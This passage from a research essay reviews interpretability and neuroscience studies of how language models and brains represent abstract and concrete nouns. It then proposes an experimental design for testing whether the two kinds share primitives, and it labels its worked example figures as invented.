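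This result is exploratory because it comes from ten topics per group, one model and one autoencoder. Other autoencoders trained on the same model might find different features. CharlesL also didn't ablate the features, so they may not affect how the model handles the words.

Larger models may have features for abstract nouns as a group. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one in Gemma 3 12B that is automatically labelled as responding to abstract nouns and not to concrete objects or people. The feature makes the model more likely to produce words such as "togetherness", "individualism" and "hypocrisy", but less likely to produce "Aspects" and "Problems", which are also abstract. Many of the words it promotes end in "-ness", "-ism" or "-ity", so it may partly track the form of a word. Even a perfect feature for abstract nouns would only identify the group, without describing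 what else its members have in common.

### Removing concreteness from word embeddings

If concreteness matters to how a model represents meaning, removing it should make the model's representations less like people's. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, tested this with 40 German nouns. Forty people saw three nouns at a time and chose the odd one out, together covering all 9,880 possible sets. Nobody mentioned concreteness until after this task, but nouns that people treated as similar still tended to have similar concreteness ratings, with a correlation of .53 after adjusting for word length, spelling and frequency.

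Iaia and colleagues compared these choices with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The embeddings came from two older word-based models, fastText and word2vec, and from German versions of BERT and GPT-2. They trained a linear formula to predict each embedding from the word's concreteness, then subtracted the prediction from the real embedding. For example, if a word's embedding is (5, 2) and the formula predicts (3, 1) from its concreteness, then (2, 1) remains.

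After this, the match with people's choices fell by an average of 20.6 per cent. It fell most, by 26 per cent, for word2vec, whose correlation with people had been .53. Removing frequency, word length or spelling similarity lowered the match by less than 7.6 per cent.

So concreteness is part of what people and these embeddings have in common, but most of the match remained without it. Concreteness might also matter less for other nouns, because Iaia and colleagues took all of theirs from a group chosen for its wide range of concreteness and kept differences in word length small.

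Imageability correlated with concreteness at .93 for these nouns, so removing either one should have lowered the match by a similar amount, but removing imageability consistently lowered it less. The exact size of the drop may therefore depend on details of the ratings.

The BERT and GPT-2 embeddings that Iaia and colleagues used also reveal little about current language models. They come from before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined a word with its context. Their method of removing concreteness also removes anything correlated with it, so the experiment can't show whether concreteness is a primitive or a mixture of other primitives.

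Kolling and Toneva studied a larger model, LLaMA2-7B, and looked at the brain activity that a list of word properties could predict but the model could not. The abstract properties did not predict significantly more of this activity than the concrete ones did, so the study gives no clear sign that the model misses more abstract information than concrete information.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

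Research on emotions suggests that language models have stable representations of abstract concepts, though the Gemma experiments might suggest otherwise. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged Claude's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

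The resulting directions responded to situations as well as to emotion words. The direction for "sad" was active when someone wrote that their dog had died, although the message didn't name the emotion. The direction for "terrified" became more active in the later layers when a message about taking a painkiller gave a dose of 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000. Only the dose changed, so the difference must have come from what the dose meant.

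Steering with these directions also changed Claude's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the direction for "blissful" to an activity's activations raised its score by an average of 212 points, which would increase an even chance of being chosen to about 77 per cent. Adding the direction for "hostile" lowered the score by an average of 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to about 15 per cent.

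The relations between the emotions were fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late layers. For example, "joy" was close to "excitement" and far from "sadness". The main dimension of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings at .81. The second corresponded roughly to intensity, with a correlation of .66.

Emotions are abstract by the usual ratings, so abstract concepts can have clear directions that respond across many contexts and affect a model's output. This is compatible with CharlesL's results because the two studies measured stability differently. One averaged over 1,200 stories, which cancels much of the variation between contexts, while CharlesL counted features in a handful of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also far more capable than Gemma 3 270M.

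Emotions may be an easy case among abstract concepts, because people feel joy directly and a story can make a character's joy obvious, while justice takes many forms. However, Sofroniew and colleagues expect that their method would also work for other concepts, and they don't claim that emotion concepts are represented more strongly than others. They didn't look for directions for concrete nouns such as "hammer", so their results can't show whether abstract or concrete concepts have clearer directions.

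*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude represents emotion concepts but doesn't have functional emotions, because these representations don't reorganise its processing the way emotions do in people. This objection matters less here, because the question of primitives concerns only how models represent concepts such as joy.

"Joy" can have a clear direction without being a primitive. The two main dimensions, pleasantness and intensity, accounted for 41 per cent of the variation among the emotion directions, so "joy" could be partly a combination of the two. Concrete concepts could use the same parts, since a party is pleasant and a thunderstorm is intense.

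## How to test for different primitives

No published experiment seems to have compared the parts of abstract and concrete concepts while keeping subject, frequency and specificity the same. The design here is a proposal for one. Researchers have used most of its methods separately, but nobody seems to have combined them. The results in the worked examples are invented.

The main test is whether the features a system uses for concrete words can also account for abstract words, and vice versa. The rival claims predict different results. The claim that the primitives differ has to be split in two, because abstract concepts could have primitives of their own or the same primitives as concrete concepts in different proportions.

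| Claim | Do features of concrete words account for abstract words? | Do features of abstract words account for concrete words? | What removing features should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate code for concrete words | yes | no | removing the extra code harms only concrete words |
| Same features, different number or overlap | yes | yes | random damage harms one kind more, but not if words have equally many features with equal overlap |
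| Each kind has its own ingredients | no | no | each removal harms mainly one kind |
| Same ingredients, different proportions | yes | yes | harm depends on how much of the ingredient a word has, whatever its kind |
| Different organisation | yes | yes | equal harm to both, though the relations between words differ |

"Yes" means about as well as the features of concrete words on one subject account for concrete words on another.

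Researchers need to test both directions. In Paivio's theory every word has a verbal code, so abstract words have no parts that concrete words lack. An experiment that tested only whether concrete features account for abstract words would miss the image code that concrete words also have. Three of the five rows have "yes" twice because they all imply that the primitives are the same. To tell those three apart, researchers have to remove features or examine the relations between words.

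### Choosing the words

Limestone and censorship, two of CharlesL's topics, differ in subject as well as in concreteness. Taking concrete and abstract words from the same subjects would avoid this problem. Examples are "handcuffs" and "justice" from law, "coin" and "debt" from money, "bandage" and "health" from medicine, and "altar" and "faith" from religion. If the features of concrete legal words account for "coin" much better than for "debt", the change of subject from law to money can't explain the difference, because both words are about money.

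Eight topics, each with 25 concrete and 25 abstract words, would give 400 words. The number of topics matters more than the number of words. If abstractness makes no difference, swapping the labels "concrete" and "abstract" within a topic shouldn't matter. Eight topics allow 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning the labels, so the real assignment would give the largest difference by chance only once in 256 times (p = .004). Four topics allow only 16 ways, so p could never fall below .06, however many words each topic had.

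Each topic should also include several kinds of abstract word, such as "greed", "debt" and "price" for money. Banks and colleagues stress that bodily feeling matters more for emotional concepts, while sensory and motor content matters more for concepts of quantity, space and time. Without this variety, researchers could mistake a feature of emotional concepts for a feature of abstract concepts in general.

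Within each subject, the two kinds of word should match on frequency, length, number of senses, variety of contexts, specificity and emotion. Frequency is especially important because sparse autoencoders are worse at recovering rare features. Existing databases contain much of this information. Tikhomirova and Wulff took their word properties from psychNorms, which combines dozens of studies and also covers semantic diversity and the age at which people learn a word. WordNet can supply the number of senses and the specificity. psychNorms covers between 703 and 79,671 words, depending on the property, so matching on more properties leaves fewer words to choose from.

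Iaia and colleagues offer a useful model on a smaller scale. They drew all their nouns from one cluster of related meanings. They chose eight concrete and eight abstract nouns, all more than one standard deviation from the cluster's average concreteness, and kept frequency, length and similarity of spelling within one standard deviation of the average. They also compared eight frequent and eight rare nouns with similar concreteness. This second comparison would also be useful here, because it shows how large a difference frequency alone can produce.

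Researchers can't match everything, though. Banks and colleagues note that people also tend to learn abstract words later and more often through explanation, find them harder to picture and to put in a context, and disagree more about their meaning. Imageability and ratings of sight and touch are so closely related to concreteness that matching on any of these would remove most of the difference under study. The age at which people learn a word is less central, and researchers could adjust for it in the analysis.

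Emotion is difficult to control for, because it may be part of what abstract concepts are built from rather than a confound. A study could use two word lists, one in which abstract and concrete words are matched on emotion and one in which they are not. If abstract words have distinctive features only in the unmatched list, those features probably concern emotion. If the difference remains in the matched list, something other than emotion must explain it.

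### Choosing the sentences

A language model's activations for a word depend on the sentence around it, so each word should appear in about 50 sentences. Half could be ordinary sentences from text. The other half should put concrete and abstract words in the same frames, such as "They were talking about the coin" and "They were talking about the debt".

The shared frames guard against the common error of mistaking a feature that responds to particular words for one that represents abstractness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features found by contrasting text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. The great majority depended on particular words or short phrases, and none was a genuine feature of reasoning. Contrasting concrete with abstract text could similarly find features that respond to "-ness" or the word "of". A feature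 should count only if it also responds to translations of the words.

Chlapanis and colleagues read the activations just before the noun. That suits a study of what models write, but the features active there may reflect the scene in the sentence as much as the noun. To test for different primitives, it would be better to read the activations at the noun itself and again at the end of the sentence, once the model has processed the whole context.

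### Measuring shared features

The simplest measure of sharing is the proportion of a word's activity that comes from features with a role in other words:

share = total strength of the word's features that also serve concrete words / total strength of all its features

A feature could count as serving concrete words if it is active in more than half the sentences for each of at least five concrete words. Chlapanis and colleagues used a similar rule to find candidate features. Suppose "debt" activates four features, at strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the ones at 4 and 2 also serve concrete legal words. Those two features account for 6 of the 10 units of activation, so the share for "debt" is 0.60.

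This number is hard to interpret without the share for "coin", which is also about money but is concrete. If the share for "coin" is 0.65, nearly all the loss comes from moving from law to money. If it is 0.90, abstractness makes a large difference. The full experiment would take the features of concrete words from seven topics, measure the share for concrete and abstract words in the eighth, and repeat this with each topic held out in turn. It would then do the same with the features of abstract words.

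The comparison with "coin" also controls for features that respond to almost any noun, because they raise the share for both words and so largely cancel out.

The Jaccard similarity that CharlesL used for Gemma doesn't have this protection. Its chance level depends on how many features could have been active. For two random sets of a and b features from a pool of N, the expected number in common is ab/N, so the similarity is roughly

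J = (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

| Size of each set | Size of pool | Expected features in common | Features in either set | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 25 | 175 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 16,384 | 0.61 | 199.4 | 0.003 |

If both groups in the Gemma experiment had 100 active features, the score of 0.102 would be below chance for the small pool and more than 30 times chance for the large one. The full dictionary is almost certainly too large a pool, because most of its features never respond to text of this kind. Frequent features raise the chance level further. If 50 features respond to every sentence, any two sets of 100 share at least those 50, so their similarity is at least 50/150, or 0.33. Shuffling the words between the two groups many times and recalculating the similarity estimates chance better than any formula, because it keeps the real frequencies of the features.

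Even a feature used only for abstract words isn't necessarily a primitive. A feature for "debt" might combine features for money, obligation and the future, all of which could also be used for concrete words such as "mortgage" or "invoice". Researchers should try to split each unshared feature with a second autoencoder, as Leask and colleagues did with the feature for Einstein. They should also train the first autoencoder with several random seeds and give most weight to features that recur.

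### Training a dictionary on one kind of word

Another way to measure sharing is to train a sparse autoencoder on activations for concrete words alone and see how well it reconstructs activations for abstract words. This avoids deciding which features count as shared. Training needs far more than 400 words, but a program could use Brysbaert's ratings to find concrete and abstract nouns throughout a large collection of text. The 400 test words should stay out of the training data.

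The usual score is the percentage of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. The results for a dictionary trained on concrete words from seven subjects might look like this:

| Test words | If primitives are shared | If abstract words have their own |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, from the seven training subjects | 85% | 85% |
| Concrete, from the eighth subject | 75% | 75% |
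| Abstract, from the eighth subject | 74% | 55% |

The drop from 85 to 75 per cent comes from the change of subject, so only a further drop is evidence about abstractness. A dictionary trained on abstract words should get the same test in reverse. Both dictionaries need the same amount of text and the same limit on how many features can be active at once. Without a limit, a dictionary with thousands of features could reconstruct almost anything by combining enough of them.

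The limit also allows a second comparison, of how many active features a dictionary needs. If a concrete dictionary needed 120 active features to reach 75 per cent for abstract words, but only 64 for concrete words on a new subject, it would be making up for parts it lacks, as in the "sidewalktree" example.

A dictionary can reconstruct data well without having found the right features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. The kind that reconstructed the data best, which picks its active features one after another, was poor at finding the true features, while the kind that found them best was relatively bad at reconstruction.

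Researchers should therefore also check how many feature directions the dictionary trained on concrete text shares with the one trained on abstract text. Peng and colleagues made this kind of comparison between dictionaries trained on different datasets. For one pair, they trained one dictionary on Wikipedia-based datasets and the other on the rest. For another, they split the datasets at random. As a similar control, researchers could train two dictionaries on random halves of the concrete text to see how much overlap to expect when the kind of word is the same. Comparing dictionaries trained on different concrete subjects would show the effect of subject.

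### Removing features in both directions

To find out whether the network uses these features, researchers have to remove them. The obvious experiment is to find one set of features that respond mainly to concrete words and another that respond mainly to abstract words, remove each set in turn, and test both kinds of word:

| Features removed | Fall in accuracy on concrete words | Fall in accuracy on abstract words |
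|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 20 points | 4 points |
| Abstract | 5 points | 18 points |

The researchers' choice of features would partly produce this double dissociation, so it would be less convincing than it looks. For example, removing a network's features for tools would probably harm its answers about tools more than its answers about food, and removing its features for food would do the opposite. Few people would then conclude that concepts of tools and food are built from different primitives.

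The features and the test words should therefore come from different topics. Researchers could count a feature as concrete if it is at least twice as active for concrete words as for abstract ones in most of seven topics. They would then remove all such features and test the network on words from an eighth topic, such as "coin" and "debt". If "handcuffs", "bandage" and "altar" depend on a general code for concrete things, removing it should also impair the network's handling of "coin" but not of "debt". If they depend only on features specific to their own topics, "coin" should be unaffected.

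The test could ask the model which of three words is closest in meaning to a fourth, a task people can also do. The model should do equally well on abstract and concrete words before it is damaged, because damage tends to affect harder questions first. Setting a feature to its average value is safer than setting it to zero, which could disrupt the network simply by producing activations it never normally has.

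Plaut and Shallice's network is a warning about the next step, since it lost mainly concrete or mainly abstract words without having a separate store for either. Three controls would help:

- The two sets of removed features should be equal in number and should account for an equal share of their own kind of word's activity. Fifty concrete features might carry 30 per cent of the activity for concrete words, while 50 abstract features carry only 10 per cent for abstract words.
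- Researchers should also remove random features that are equally frequent and equally strong. If this harms abstract words more, they may simply have fewer features to spare.
- The amount of damage should rise in small steps. A dissociation that appears only at one level of damage, as the loss of mainly concrete words did in Plaut and Shallice's network, is poor evidence for separate parts.

Existing scores based on ablation are not reliable enough for the experiment proposed here. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a similar standard test. The test trains a classifier for each of several related categories, such as professions, and removes the features that matter most to one classifier. The score is how much more the removal harms that classifier than the others.

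Chanin ran the test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, and a difference of less than 0.083 between two single runs could be due to the seed alone. With 500 removed, the score varied less, but it fell as an autoencoder was trained longer, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Researchers should therefore judge the damage from removing features by the model's own answers instead of by a classifier, and repeat the experiment with many seeds.

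### Changing what the network learns from

If sight supplies primitives for concrete words, a network trained on pictures should have features that a text-only network lacks. Roy and colleagues suggest controlling for word frequency in such comparisons by counting words in large public text collections and measuring surprisal, which is higher when a language model assigns a word a lower probability.

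Training three small models from scratch would be a cleaner test than comparing existing ones. All three would learn from the same text, including the captions of a large set of pictures. One would see no pictures, another would see each picture with its caption, and the last would see the same pictures with the captions shuffled. The model with shuffled captions would get as much visual training as the one with correct captions, but it couldn't learn from the pictures what the words mean. If concrete words gain new features that survive the ablation tests only in the model with correctly captioned pictures, sight supplies something that text doesn't. If abstract words gain as many such features, the benefit isn't specific to concrete concepts.

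Researchers could also save copies of each model during training, as Roy and colleagues propose, and see when features appear. Features of abstract words might appear later than those of equally frequent concrete words, much as people learn abstract words later. That alone wouldn't show that abstract and concrete features have different parts. But if researchers could rebuild a late feature's direction from a few earlier features, it would probably be a compound. If the late features for "debt" and "guilt" consisted of early features that are also used for "coin" and "handcuffs", that would be good evidence for shared primitives. The same feature might have different labels in the dictionaries for different stages, so researchers would need to match features by the words that activate them as well as by direction.

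Ordinary training mixes thousands of concepts, which makes it hard to tell how a model learns any one of them. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by teaching models facts from a public database about 500 concrete and 500 abstract concepts, with each concept's real name replaced by an invented one. A model might learn, for example, that a "blicket" can run and has four legs.

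Concepts interfered with each other more when they were similar. After GPT-2 Large learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 57.5 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when it learned the concept with the 100 least similar ones. Similar concepts also relied on more of the same connections inside the network. They still interfered when their facts had no words in common.

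One possible test doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. A model would learn an invented concrete concept together with 100 others, all concrete in one run and all abstract in another, with the same average similarity to the invented concept in both runs. If abstract and concrete concepts are built from different primitives, the abstract ones should interfere less with learning the invented concept. Equal interference would favour shared primitives, though it could also come from the parts of the network that handle the form of the training sentences.

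### The same words in the brain

The brain part of the experiment would use the same 400 words. Each person would spend two hours in the scanner, with three six-second presentations of each word. Researchers would then train an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a word's features, on concrete words from seven subjects. They would test it on both concrete and abstract words from the eighth.

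*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) shows that features from a sparse autoencoder can be used for this kind of test. Eight people heard 200 sentences three times each during very detailed fMRI scans. For each small cube of brain tissue, the study identified the few features from the language model Gemma 2 2B that best predicted its activity. About 18 features per cube predicted the activity nearly as well as the model's full activations.

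Some cubes responded more to abstract sentences and others to concrete ones, and the two groups depended on different features. Of the 160 cubes that preferred abstract sentences, 144 were more active when a feature for emotional talk was active, and 156 were less active when a feature for scenery was active. But the researchers had chosen the cubes for their opposite preferences, so it is unsurprising that different features predicted the activity of each group. To test for shared primitives, they would need to check whether the same cube responds to a feature in the same way in abstract and concrete words.

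Lepori and colleagues used a similar test to compare areas of the brain. They checked whether the features that predicted one cube of the brain also predicted another, with the same positive or negative effects. Across the language areas, features transferred almost as well to cubes in other areas (a score of 0.50) as to cubes in the same area (0.51). The proposed experiment would apply the same test to words, checking whether the effects of features learned from "handcuffs" and "bandage" also predict the response to "debt".

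An encoding model could score lower on abstract words for several reasons other than different primitives, including noise. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites evidence that people differ more in how they define abstract concepts, and that brain responses vary more between people in areas linked to abstract and social meaning. Each kind of word therefore needs its own noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given how consistent the responses are. If the model scores .30 for concrete words with a ceiling of .60, and .20 for abstract words with a ceiling of .40, it reaches half the ceiling in both cases.

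Difficulty is another possible cause, because several brain areas that seem to respond more to one kind of word may be responding to effort. The proposed experiment should therefore include surprisal and each person's reaction times as predictors. Lepori and colleagues always included surprisal, and in one frontal area the language model's features did not significantly improve predictions beyond it.

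The least obvious cause of failure is too little variety in the training words. An encoding model can't learn how the brain responds to emotion from "coin", "bandage" and "altar" if all three are emotionally neutral. It would then fail on "guilt" even if the brain used one emotion system for concrete and abstract words. The concrete words should include emotional ones, such as "coffin" and "gift", and the abstract words should include some with sensory or motor content, such as "fitness". The same precaution applies to the dictionaries.

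The encoding model could also fail because the language model lacks something the brain has. Adding human ratings on Binder's features as predictors would test this, much as Kolling and Toneva compared a model's activations with scores for similar properties. If the ratings transfer from concrete to abstract words and the language model's features don't, the failure comes from the language model.

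If both systems are tested on the same words, researchers could check whether the features that were essential to both kinds of word in the ablation tests also account for the transfer in the brain. Agreement would still be only correlational evidence about the brain. For causal evidence, researchers could give the same word task to people with brain damage, ideally in groups large enough that the results don't depend on a few unusual people.

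### Checking the method on known primitives

Before applying these methods to a real network, researchers should test them on data where the right answer is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data are a good starting point. They contain 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, and 10,880 of the features form hierarchies like the one from "animal" to "poodle". Some features tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest.

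Researchers could test their method on two kinds of artificial "words", "concrete" and "abstract", and control which features the two kinds share. In one version, both kinds would use the same features in different proportions. In others, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the features of the "abstract" words would be unique to them. People who don't know which version they have would then run the whole analysis. If they find separate primitives in the first version, the method needs to be fixed. If they find none in the 10 per cent version, a null result from a real network wouldn't rule out a difference of that size.

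Some versions should also make the abstract words rarer, or give them fewer features, while keeping the primitives the same. These would show whether the matching and the controls for damage work.

Errors are likely even in these favourable conditions, where every feature really is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score to measure how well autoencoder features detected the true ones. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect detection. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true answers averaged 0.97.

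When the autoencoder misses features, words look less alike than they are. Suppose two words have the same ten features, and the autoencoder detects each feature in each word 90 per cent of the time. On average, it finds 8.1 features in both words and 9.9 in at least one, so their measured Jaccard similarity is about 0.82 instead of 1.

Chanin's audit included controls that would help locate such errors, including a dictionary with random weights, which should fail, and a perfect dictionary made from the true features. If the measure gives the wrong result for the perfect dictionary, the measure is faulty, but if it does so only for the trained dictionary, the problem is in the autoencoder.

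### Which results would decide

The best evidence for a separate code would be that the features of concrete words account for abstract words, while the features of abstract words leave much of concrete words like "coin" and "bandage" unexplained. Removing the unexplained part from a network would make it worse at handling concrete words on new topics, but not abstract ones. In the brain, an encoding model trained on concrete words should predict responses to abstract words in language areas, but much less so in visual areas.

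To show that abstract concepts have primitives of their own, a test would also have to find features that abstract concepts use and concrete ones don't. Those features would need to recur across random seeds, have no simpler parts that concrete concepts share, and matter for abstract words on subjects that weren't used to select the features. The dissociation should also hold at every level of damage. This is the most demanding result in the design, and the only one that would show that "justice" has primitives that no concrete concept uses.

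If both directions succeed, the primitives are probably the same and the remaining claims concern how concepts use them:

- If the number of features matters, random damage should harm the words with fewer features, and the gap should close for words with equally many. If overlap matters instead, abstract words should have fewer features that stay active in all 50 sentences, and words with an equally stable core should suffer equally.
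- If proportions matter, removing an emotion feature should harm "coffin" as much as an abstract word with the same amount of emotion.
- If organisation matters, the similarities between words should follow different rules for the two kinds. Shared features would predict which concrete words are close together, for example, while occurring in the same texts would predict it for abstract words.

These three explanations could all be partly true, so the experiment should estimate the size of each effect instead of naming a winner.

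To conclude that the primitives are the same, researchers also need to set a limit in advance on how much the two kinds of word can differ, because a small study can easily find no significant difference even when the difference is large. They might decide that a dictionary for concrete words must lose no more than two percentage points when applied to "debt" instead of "coin", and check that the whole margin of error falls within this limit.

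Some problems would remain even if all the tests worked. Words that people find hard to picture are nearly always abstract, so no word list can fully separate abstractness from difficulty of picturing. Human ratings of concreteness depend mostly on sight and touch, and a different definition could change which words count as abstract. The feature-based tests all look for directions, so they could miss a primitive that takes more than one dimension. Language models also learn from text that people wrote. A model could share features between "coin" and "debt" because human language does, which would be little evidence that other kinds of network would do the same.

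The matched words would also be slightly unusual. Few abstract nouns are specific, so matching on specificity means pairing words like "belief" with general concrete words like "container". Matching on variety of contexts would favour abstract words with unusually stable meanings, and perhaps exclude "justice". Researchers could check whether the answer changes when they repeat the final analysis on typical words, using statistical adjustments instead of matching.
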